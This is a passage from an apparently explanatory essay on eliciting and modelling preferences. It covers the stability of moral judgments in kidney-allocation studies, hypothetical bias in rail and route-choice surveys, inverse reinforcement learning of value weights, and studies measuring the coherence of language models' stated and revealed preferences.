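Asking the same question again doesn't test sincerity, because people can repeat an insincere answer as reliably as a sincere one. The participants in the kidney studies had little reason to mislead anyone, since no real patient depended on their answers. A nurse who knows the ward will use her answers to set the rota has more to gain from exaggerating.

Honest people can also answer a different question from the one intended. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed people about kidney allocation and asked them to describe how they made their decisions. Many confused this with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. In a record of overall comparisons, some passengers could similarly have ticked the trip they would take and others the trip they think a sensible person should take.

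People don't always know what guides their choices. At the end of the repeated sessions in *Moral Change or Noise?*, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. The most consistent participants based their choices on few features, but their scores matched those choices worst, probably because they named more features as relevant than they had used. This is a reason to infer weights from comparisons instead of asking for them, although it doesn't show whether people act on the preferences they state.

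### The same question a few days later

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed members of the public pairs of fictional patients and asked which one should receive the only available kidney. In the second of two studies, the descriptions gave each patient's elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, obesity and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

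Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the features to make the pairs harder to recognise. They intended three pairs to be easy, with nearly everyone choosing the same patient, and three to divide people. *Moral Change or Noise?* used a similar design with more people and more features.

| | Boerstler and colleagues, first study | Boerstler and colleagues, second study | *Moral Change or Noise?* |
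|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 19 | 52 | 404 |
| Sessions | Up to 10 | Up to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Features per patient | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Departures from a person's usual choice | Easy pairs: 1% or less; hard pairs: 5–10% | Easy pairs: 1% or less; hard pairs: 12–14% | 6–20%, depending on the pair |

The last row shows how often people chose the patient they usually didn't choose. Two answers from the same person differ more often than that. For example, if someone picks patient A 86 per cent of the time, two of their answers will differ 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Some participants in the second study never wavered and others wavered a lot, which lowers the average, but two answers from the same person to the same hard pair still differed about one time in five.

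These results limit how accurately any value system can reproduce people's answers. A value system ranks a pair the same way every time, so even the best value system for each participant could reproduce only 86 to 88 per cent of the answers on the hard pairs in the second study. If rail passengers are as inconsistent in their trade-offs, the 96 per cent of answers that the rail model without value structure reproduced must include many that don't reflect a stable preference.

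The best predictor of a changed answer was how close the two patients were by the participant's own standards. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each participant gave each feature, then calculated a total for each patient. On the hard pairs, participants with a wider gap between the totals gave more consistent answers (a correlation of 0.43). The number of differences between the patients didn't explain the changed answers, since one easy pair differed on all five features, as the hard pairs did, and people stuck to their choice 99 per cent of the time. Nor did haste, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one hard pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer.

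The result about closeness is partly circular, because the estimates came from all of a participant's answers, including those about the repeated pairs, and inconsistent answers about a pair bring its two estimated totals closer together. In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights from only the other pairs, and closeness still predicted changed answers. People who spread their attention over more features also changed their answers more often.

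Choices between options that a person values almost equally are the most informative about that person's weights, but they are also the most likely to change when the question is repeated. Adaptive questioning selects such pairs, so it collects the least repeatable answers.

### Wavering or a change of mind

A passenger may give inconsistent answers because her priorities are fixed but some choices are close, or because her priorities have changed. A program should average over her answers in the first case and probably give more weight to the recent ones in the second.

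Boerstler and colleagues looked for changed priorities by fitting a separate model to each person's answers from each session and comparing the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs. Sixty answers are too few to determine a model precisely, so even simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without mistakes produced models that agreed on only 88.6 per cent. The gap of about nine points between real and simulated participants therefore came from wavering, changed priorities or both.

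Models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent of pairs, so participants seem to have agreed with their past selves only slightly more than with strangers. The comparison makes this difference look smaller than it is, because the models of the same person used only one session each and so were less precise than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions.

Comparing sessions at different intervals is a better test of whether preferences change. If people only waver, sessions a week apart should agree as well as sessions two days apart. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, agreement fell only slightly as the interval grew (a correlation of −0.12). So priorities seem to have changed a little, but most of the inconsistency was already present between sessions close together.

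Keswani and colleagues also grouped participants by how consistent their answers and fitted models were. The 153 people who scored low on both showed large and growing changes in their feature weights. But the measure of change is a running sum of squared differences between consecutive sessions, so it can only grow. Fitted weights would also change between sessions if someone with fixed priorities gave noisy answers.

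For this group, a model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate on held-out pairs 16 percentage points higher than for the 147 most consistent people. Some of that is unavoidable, because even a model with exactly the right weights can't predict someone's choice when they are equally likely to choose either patient.

All these participants were laypeople judging invented cases over a period of days. Changes over months or years could be larger. Only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the larger study completed at least three sessions. If the people who stayed were more conscientious than those who left, the figures understate how much people's judgments change.

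### Choices and valuations

If answers are noisy, preference reversals seem to be weaker evidence against an underlying ranking. Earlier researchers compared the share of people who choose the safer bet with the share whose valuations favour it, and took any difference as a sign that preferences are unstable or that one of the methods is biased. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that the shares can differ even if everyone's preferences are perfectly stable.

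Suppose a person can take either a sure payment of y francs or a lottery ticket whose true value to her is y* francs. When she chooses, a random error e₁ distorts her sense of the ticket's value, so she takes the sure payment if y is greater than y* + e₁. When she states the ticket's value, she makes a different error and says y* + e₂. Both answers depend on the same y*, but the errors may differ in size.

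Suppose the sure payment is 14 francs and the ticket is really worth 16 to her. If her errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 francs for choices and 1 franc for valuations, she will take the sure payment 31 per cent of the time but value the ticket below 14 francs only 2 per cent of the time. A group of people like her, each of whom always prefers the ticket, would still look much more cautious when choosing than when naming prices, which is the pattern the earlier experiments found.

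If preferences are stable and errors are symmetric, a person who prefers the ticket should favour it at least half the time by either method. This condition is much harder to violate than exact equality, especially when the data combine people with different preferences and errors. Stable preferences are compatible with three quarters of all possible combinations of the two shares under the paper's weakest assumptions about the errors, and with half under its strictest.

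O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 experiments from earlier research and to 424 in which the same people made choices and stated valuations. In most experiments in both sets, people looked more cautious when choosing than when stating valuations. But even under the strictest assumptions, only 20 per cent of the earlier experiments and 12 per cent of the others had results that departed from what stable preferences allow by more than chance would explain.

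That could mean that preferences are stable or that the tests are too weak to show otherwise. The second set of experiments allowed a stronger test because the researchers could compare each person's choice with their valuation. Assuming that preferences and errors both follow bell curves, they rejected stability in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of data. But the direction was inconsistent, with choices looking more cautious in about half of the groups and valuations in the other half. A rejection may also mean that preferences or errors don't follow bell curves.

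These experiments concern money and risk, so the percentages don't carry over to comfort or fairness. But the reasoning applies to any survey that asks each question once. A passenger's one answer may go against her own preference, and a mismatch between her ratings and her choices doesn't show that she has no preference.

### Do people add up weighted values?

Using a weighted sum also assumes that people combine their reasons by adding them up. In the interviews, Keswani and colleagues asked 20 people in the United States to imagine sitting on a hospital committee, judge three pairs of kidney patients and explain their decisions. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature as more than a simple quantity. For example, one participant thought it mattered whether a patient had children but not whether there were one or two, because the suffering would be enormous either way.

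A model that adds up weighted features, such as the number of children, could not represent such thresholds. Value system learning adds up weighted values, and the alignment function for each value can take any shape, so a network could learn to score a patient 0 for "protecting families" if there are no children and 1 if there are any. The shared grounding would be a bigger obstacle, since another participant might count every child.

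Rules that depend on the pair are harder to accommodate. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means a difference of five years or less:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 18 | 0 |

The participant prefers X to Y because their years are close and X has more dependents, and prefers Y to Z for the same reason. But X and Z are eight years apart, so the participant prefers Z to X. These three answers form a cycle, which no value system can reproduce. The participant would give the same answers every time, so the cycle doesn't come from carelessness or indecision.

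A strict order of priority, in which dependents matter only if the years of life are exactly equal, causes less trouble because a large enough weight on years gives the same ranking for any finite list of patients. But that weight wouldn't describe a real exchange rate, since someone with this priority wouldn't give up a single year for any number of dependents.

Fixed weights could explain some remarks that sound like descriptions of changing weights. One participant reported giving waiting time more weight in one comparison because the patients were otherwise similar. But waiting time would also decide a weighted sum with fixed weights when the other features are nearly equal. Other participants did add up features. One gave each patient a point for every advantage, then counted dependents and years of life more heavily. When the researchers described five strategies, many participants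 said that weighing the features came closest to what they did, although they couldn't give exact weights.

Four people changed their minds during the interview about whether a patient characteristic mattered. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then used them as a sign of how well a patient would live after the transplant. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some wanted more information about the patients. A single set of weights doesn't show these doubts. People who fill in missing details differently on different days will also seem inconsistent.

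Twenty interviews can show that people use these rules but not how common they are. The interviewees' explanations may also be tidier than the thinking that led to their choices. A weighted sum that puts trips in the right order may be enough for ranking them, but it also has to resemble the way a passenger decides if it is used to tell her how much she cares about comfort.

### What a preference leaves out

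In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using preferences as a stand-in for values at all. They call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. It might refer to what someone would choose, what they like or what they judge best overall. Concepts such as health, beauty and honesty are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it. People build their preferences out of thick concepts, and a program that learns only the preferences may be unable to extend them to new options.

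In the kidney interviews, most participants favoured patients who had waited longer, but for different reasons. Some took a long wait as a sign of urgency, some thought of the years already spent on dialysis, and others considered it fair to serve people in turn. Given two otherwise similar patients, they would all choose the one who had waited longer. But if one patient has just joined the list and will die within months, while the other has waited ten years in a stable condition, those who care about urgency will choose the new patient, and those who care about turns may still choose the one who has waited.

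Value system learning addresses this problem by collecting judgments about named values as well as overall preferences. If participants say which choice is fairer and which responds better to urgent need, a program can assign two groups of them different weights on these values and predict where their choices will differ.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a similar model, in which people evaluate the options by several concepts, weigh the evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. The alignment functions correspond to the first step and the value weights to the second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also mention reinforcement learning with several separate rewards, the framework of both 2026 papers, as one way to build such a model.

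This answer is incomplete, however, because an alignment comparison is still a bare preference, restricted to one value. It records that Ben finds the repayment rota fairer, but not his reason, which is that he thinks helpers deserve something back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a list of observable features can capture every value. For example, to judge whether an action is helpful, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do. A network given only the action can learn which actions people called helpful, but it may misjudge the same action when the other person has a different goal.

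A weighted sum also assumes that people can always trade one value against another. Their counterexample is someone who must choose between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure country without political freedom. The third step of their model can start with some pairs unranked, whereas value weights rank every pair.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) raises the related objection that preferences mix values with other signals. Asking about comfort separately keeps some of those signals out of the comfort scores, but the overall comparisons still contain them. For example, a passenger who picks the direct train out of habit will seem to care more about comfort than she does.

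### Checks to build into a survey

Repeating even one pair per person is worthwhile. If each of the 388 rail passengers had judged one pair twice, and 20 per cent had changed their answer, the margin of error on that rate would have been about four percentage points. That is accurate enough for the whole sample, though one repeated pair is too little to judge any one passenger's consistency. If the two answers are independent, a change rate of 20 per cent also means that no fixed set of rankings could be expected to reproduce more than about 89 per cent of the answers to such pairs. A model that does better on the answers used to fit it has probably fitted some of their random variation.

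The repeated pairs should include easy ones, which mainly test attention, and close ones, which show how much people waver. Some should be repeated within the same session and others days later. If answers change more often after several days than within a session, people may have changed their minds, or they may have remembered their earlier answers during the session. It helps to store the date of every answer, which the published format for the comparisons omits. Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't replace a repeat. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues made participants confirm every choice, and people went back to change their answers less than 2 per cent of the time.

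If a passenger always ticks the left-hand box, her answers will look consistent when a question is repeated exactly but contradict each other when the two trips swap places. Researchers who swap the trips in every repeat can't tell this habit from ordinary wavering, so some repeats should keep the original order.

People who find two options equally good may pick one today and the other next week without changing their minds. If they are forced to choose, this looks like instability, so a tie should be one of the allowed answers. "I can't compare these" should be a separate answer. Both answers also give people an easy way to avoid thinking, so researchers should check whether some participants use them for nearly every pair.

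When someone changes an answer, the record of choices can't show why. In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues concluded that they needed people's reasons to distinguish a considered change from fatigue or distraction. A short question such as "Last time you chose the other train. What made the difference?" might reveal a misread fare, a near-tie or a new concern. But asking for reasons can change people's minds. Two of the interviewed participants revised their view of whether dependents mattered when the researchers asked them to explain it. It is therefore safer to ask after recording all the choices, and to store any revised answer alongside the original.

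## Whether stated preferences match behaviour

A passenger may choose the direct train every time a survey offers it and still buy the cheaper ticket at the station. Repeating the question can't reveal this, because she gives up nothing by ticking a box. The actual journey takes money and an afternoon, which is one reason to observe what she buys instead of surveying her.

### Asking and watching

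Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. Its great advantage is that the person had something to lose by choosing badly. Its main weakness is that behaviour shows only the chosen option. If a passenger always takes train a out of a, b and c, and the operator then withdraws a, a planner with only that record cannot tell whether to recommend b or c.

The same weakness affects the weights. For the driver who chose between the city centre and the motorway, the original scores give the motorway the higher total whenever her weight on efficiency is below about 0.73. If she takes the motorway every day for a year, she might care only about fuel, or she might care more than twice as much about time as about fuel.

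Behaviour also depends on habit, constraint and error, as well as values. A father may take the 7:12 train because the nursery opens at seven, and a commuter may never have noticed a cheaper connection. A program that explains every choice by speed, cost and comfort will wrongly attribute the father's choice to the weight he gives one of them. The attributes of real options also tend to vary together, which is why Vrtic and Axhausen couldn't estimate the effect of the fare from observed trips.

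Comparisons avoid some of these problems. Researchers can ask about b and c directly, or about an unbuilt line, and can vary the fare independently of the travel time. Observed behaviour can't really replace alignment comparisons, since buying a ticket doesn't show which train the buyer finds more comfortable. It could at most replace the overall comparisons, where it also matters most that respondents don't have to pay for what they choose.

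### How large the gap is

In their two-part review, *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues define hypothetical bias as the deviation that arises when researchers collect choices in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. "More realistic" covers a lot of ground. The review distinguishes five degrees of realism and counts how many studies have compared an ordinary hypothetical survey with each of the other four:

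| Setting | Example for route choice | Studies using it as the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Survey without consequences | Online questionnaire | |
| Experiment with some real consequences | Driving simulator in which people sit through the travel time and pay real tolls | 39 |
| Experiment in the field | People drive set trips at set times in their own cars | 7 |
| Choices that people report or know someone is recording | Routes drawn on a map or logged by a GPS device | 16 |
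| Choices observed without affecting them | Mobile phone data from the network operator | 7 |

So most of the evidence compares one artificial setting with a somewhat less artificial one, and very few studies compare surveys with undisturbed behaviour.

*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) combined 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent on average. Indirect methods, which infer the amount from choices or rankings, produced larger overstatements than direct questions. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reviewed 159 comparisons, in which hypothetical amounts averaged 3.2 times the actual ones. That review covers contingent valuation, where researchers describe a good and ask what people would pay for it, so its figure shouldn't be applied to choices between two trains.

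Neither average is much evidence about value weights, because an exaggeration that affects all the values equally leaves the weights unchanged. A passenger who says she would pay 60 francs for a trip but would really pay only 50 may still trade comfort against speed at the same rate in both settings. The first part of the review reports this pattern in many choice experiments, where the bias appears in the total amount people would pay and in how often they would buy at all, but not in the rates at which they trade one attribute for another. The bias also varies by field. Health studies often find a negligible bias, studies of consumer behaviour and transport find a significant one, and environmental studies disagree.

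In transport, the bias goes the other way. The value of travel time is a rate of exchange between money and time, here in francs per hour. Krčál and co-authors, quoted by Haghani and colleagues, write that most studies find a substantially lower value in surveys than in real trips. Suppose a survey gives 20 francs an hour and ticket sales give 30. If time is scored in hours and cost in tens of francs, the survey implies weights of 0.67 on time and 0.33 on cost, while the sales imply 0.75 and 0.25.

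The survey may still be right, because people on a real journey may misjudge how long the alternatives take. Suppose a passenger pays 5 francs to avoid what feels like a 15-minute delay. By her own estimate, she is paying 20 francs an hour. If the delay would really have lasted 10 minutes, a researcher using the timetable would calculate 30 francs an hour. A survey that states the exact minutes would remove the misjudgement and the extra 10 francs it adds. In this example, her hypothetical answer describes her priorities better than her purchase does.

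Researchers can reduce the bias in several ways. Before the questions, they can warn people that hypothetical answers tend to differ from real ones, remind them of their budget or ask them to swear an oath of honesty. They can also base the questions on each person's own experience, as the Swiss rail survey did, or ask afterwards how certain people were and adjust the results. According to Haghani and colleagues, these methods work overall, though not uniformly. The direction of the bias matters, since a warning that people usually overstate what they would pay could push a travel survey's value of time further below the value from real trips.

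### Fitting one model to both sources

Another remedy in the review is revealed-preference-assisted estimation, which uses observed choices to correct a model of survey answers. Transport researchers commonly do this by fitting one model to both records. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing one trip over another is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−s × gap)),

where the gap is the difference between the two trips' totals. The number s is 1 for survey answers, and the researchers estimate it for observed trips. It's needed because the two sources contain different amounts of noise. Haghani and colleagues note that survey data typically have the smallest measurement error and undisturbed behaviour the largest, since a researcher knows exactly what was on the form but has to guess much of what a traveller saw.

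In the table below, sensitivity is the effect of one minute or one franc on the gap, after multiplying by s.

| Source | Sensitivity per minute | Sensitivity per franc | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.04 | 0.12 | 20 francs |
| Observed trips, first case | 0.02 | 0.06 | 20 francs |
| Observed trips, second case | 0.03 | 0.06 | 30 francs |

In the first case, the observed choices are noisier but imply the same priorities, and setting s to 0.5 reconciles the two sources. In the second, no single value of s works, because it would have to be 0.75 for minutes and 0.5 for francs. The researchers then have to let at least one sensitivity differ between the sources. They might sensibly take the value of time from the trips and the relative importance of changes and headway from the survey, since real timetables seldom vary changes and headway independently. The formula doesn't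 determine which source to trust for each attribute, so someone has to decide.

Value system learning has no counterpart to the multiplier s. If a designer added ticket purchases to a passenger's survey answers, the extra noise could make her priorities look more balanced than they are, just as careless answers can. Adding one multiplier per data source would fix this with a small change to the method.

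### Firefighters and drivers

In the 2026 paper on agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the two sources separately. The program first learns the grounding from experts' graded comparisons, then learns each agent's weights from that agent's behaviour. It learns the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which adjusts them until a simulated agent takes each action in each situation about as often as the observed agent does.

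The tests used two simulated tasks. In the first, six firefighters in a burning high-rise gave professionalism weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and gave the remaining weight to proximity. This task has 1,200 possible situations, and each run lasts 50 actions. In the second, ten drivers with different weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency crossed a part of Shanghai's road network with 714 segments.

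The first stage went well in both. When the researchers applied the same weights to the true and the learned scores, the two agreed on about 99 per cent of 1,000 random pairs for the firefighters and on all of them for the drivers. The program then recovered every firefighter's weights to within 0.002. With the drivers it reproduced the routes perfectly in all ten runs, apart from choices between equally good routes, yet it often got the weights wrong. These are five of the ten drivers, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency:

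| True weights | Learned weights | Random pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98.1% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute errors like the one in the second row to the correlation between the values. Faster roads also use less fuel, so the program can move weight from efficiency to sustainability without changing the route.

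There is probably a second reason. The simulated firefighters act partly at random, but take better actions more often than worse ones. Their second choices therefore appear in the record, which solves the problem of options a, b and c, because an agent that takes b more often than c reveals that it ranks b higher. The drivers always take the best route, so their behaviour doesn't show how they rank the others.

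Learning from inconsistent choices takes many observations, however. Suppose the driver from the earlier example chose between the city and the motorway with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model. With a weight of 2/3 on efficiency, she would take the motorway on about 52 per cent of trips. After 100 trips, an estimate of that weight would typically still be off by about 0.18. This difficulty did not arise when the program learned the firefighters' weights almost perfectly, because the researchers gave it each agent's exact action probabilities instead of a sample of its actions.

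The experiments also can't show whether stated preferences match behaviour, because the comparisons and the behaviour came from the same reward functions and so couldn't conflict. The model assumes that values come first in every decision and that anything else, such as other needs and goals, can only break ties. The father on the 7:12 doesn't fit that assumption. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues expect records of real behaviour to be fairly easy to collect. They may be right, but the decisions people make don't necessarily follow their values. The researchers leave tests on real sequences of decisions to future work.

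### Asking language models

Researchers can also question language models almost without limit. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so that a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

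A list of 500 outcomes makes 124,750 pairs, so a program chose the most informative ones as it went along. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a version of Thurstone's model, which gives each outcome x an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1, a lead of one point gives a probability of 0.76. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one can record that the answers about one outcome are more erratic than those about another.

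The larger models' answers fitted such scores better. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but fewer than 1 per cent did in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, but they fitted a single score to overall comparisons, without a grounding or value weights.

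Researchers derive exchange rates by asking about different quantities of the same thing and fitting a curve, a ln N + b, to the scores for N units. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly. Because the curve is logarithmic, small differences in score produce large ratios. If a is 0.5 for both countries and the variances are 1, a ratio of ten to one needs a score gap of only 1.15. With that gap, the model would choose the Japanese life over one American life 79 per cent of the time, which is a real bias but a much weaker one than "ten to one" suggests.

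### Values in the abstract and in a dilemma

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how closely language models' stated preferences match those their choices imply. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For the stated ranking, they asked each model which of two values it puts first. For the revealed ranking, they had it choose between two actions in each of 3,000 written dilemmas and counted which values the chosen actions served. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

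The result depended heavily on whether a model could answer "equal preference" or "depends":

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

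Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise in the second row to the loss of weak preferences. A model forced to choose between privacy and creativity will name one even if it has no settled priority, which adds noise to the ranking. The fall in the third row has a similar cause, since many models answered most dilemmas neutrally and left too few choices to rank 16 values.

Sparse data may also be a problem in the second row. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, and the models gave neutral answers to between 48 and 100 per cent of the questions about values. If 80 per cent are neutral, 24 pairs are left, and each value appears in only three of them on average. The higher correlation is encouraging, but it covers only the priorities that a model stated, not all 16.

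The word "revealed" can also mislead. Nothing happens when a model picks an action in a written dilemma, so by the standards of research on people, both rankings come from a hypothetical survey. The study compares answers about which values are important with overall comparisons of actions, and the two can differ even when the model is sincere. Like Anna and Ben with their rotas, a model may rank fairness first in both settings but apply the word differently from the researchers who labelled the actions.

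Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. The correlation rose for a few models and fell for many, including all the Claude models. They cite earlier work in which similar instructions improved agreement by about 23 per cent with three values but only about 4 per cent with six. Anyone who hopes to apply a person's learned value system by pasting the ranking into a chatbot's instructions should therefore check whether the chatbot's choices follow it.

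The warning about answer formats also applies to surveys of people. A survey that forces a choice and one that accepts "it depends" can produce different rankings from the same respondents, and therefore different gaps between stated preferences and behaviour. However, the size of the effect in models doesn't carry over to people. Developers train many models to avoid taking sides, which may be why some answered "depends" to nearly everything.

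### Seven steps of one quantity

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object to treating low rates of cycles as strong evidence of coherence, because one can fit scores to almost any fixed set of choices. They argue that the real test is whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B.

A language model wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list, varying one property of each statement, such as the severity of a recession. After checks by people and a second model, 100 of these seven-step series remained. Every step was compared with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair and half the time in reverse order. This gives 3,000 preference curves for each model, one for each pairing of a series with an outside statement. A curve passes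 if it never falls as the statement improves. One that reaches 0.50 at the fourth step and falls to 0.48 at the fifth fails, even if it reaches 0.90 by the seventh.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of the curves passed, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. When the models compared two steps of one ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. So they could usually tell which version was better, but their choices didn't always reflect this when they compared each version with a third statement. A passenger would be similarly inconsistent if they preferred a 20-franc train ticket to the same ticket at 22 francs, but chose the coach over the train at 20 francs and the train over the coach at 22.

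This result is compatible with the earlier one, although the two appear to conflict. A curve fails if it dips at any of its six steps, so if each step had an independent 8 per cent chance of a dip, only about 61 per cent of curves would pass. The ladders also consist of similar statements, where reversals are most likely, whereas three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 will usually be far apart.

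The pass rate is also flawed because it counts a completely flat curve as a success. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but Ajayi and colleagues describe its curves as notably flat, and it had a statistically reliable trend in only 58 per cent of cases, the lowest share of all. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning passed only 25.3 per cent of the time but had a reliable trend in 86.1 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 was more consistent partly because it responded less to the property that changed. The lowest pass rate isn't quite comparable with the others either, because the researchers calculated that model's win rates from its internal probabilities, so even a tiny dip could count as a failure.

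Larger models didn't do consistently better. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model had the highest pass rate both with and without reasoning. Reasoning before answering raised the rate for five of the six models tested both ways, by as much as 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, but lowered it from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent for GLM-4.5.

A survey of people could use the ladder with only three questions, each offering the same coach against the same train, with the train at 20, 23 and 26 francs. Someone who takes the train at 26 francs but not at 23 has misread a question, wavered or used the price as a sign of quality. The survey should space the questions out, or ask them in separate sessions, because people remember their answers. The language models were given each question without the earlier ones, but a passenger who sees all three fares in a row can make her answers consistent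 without having a settled view of what the journey is worth.
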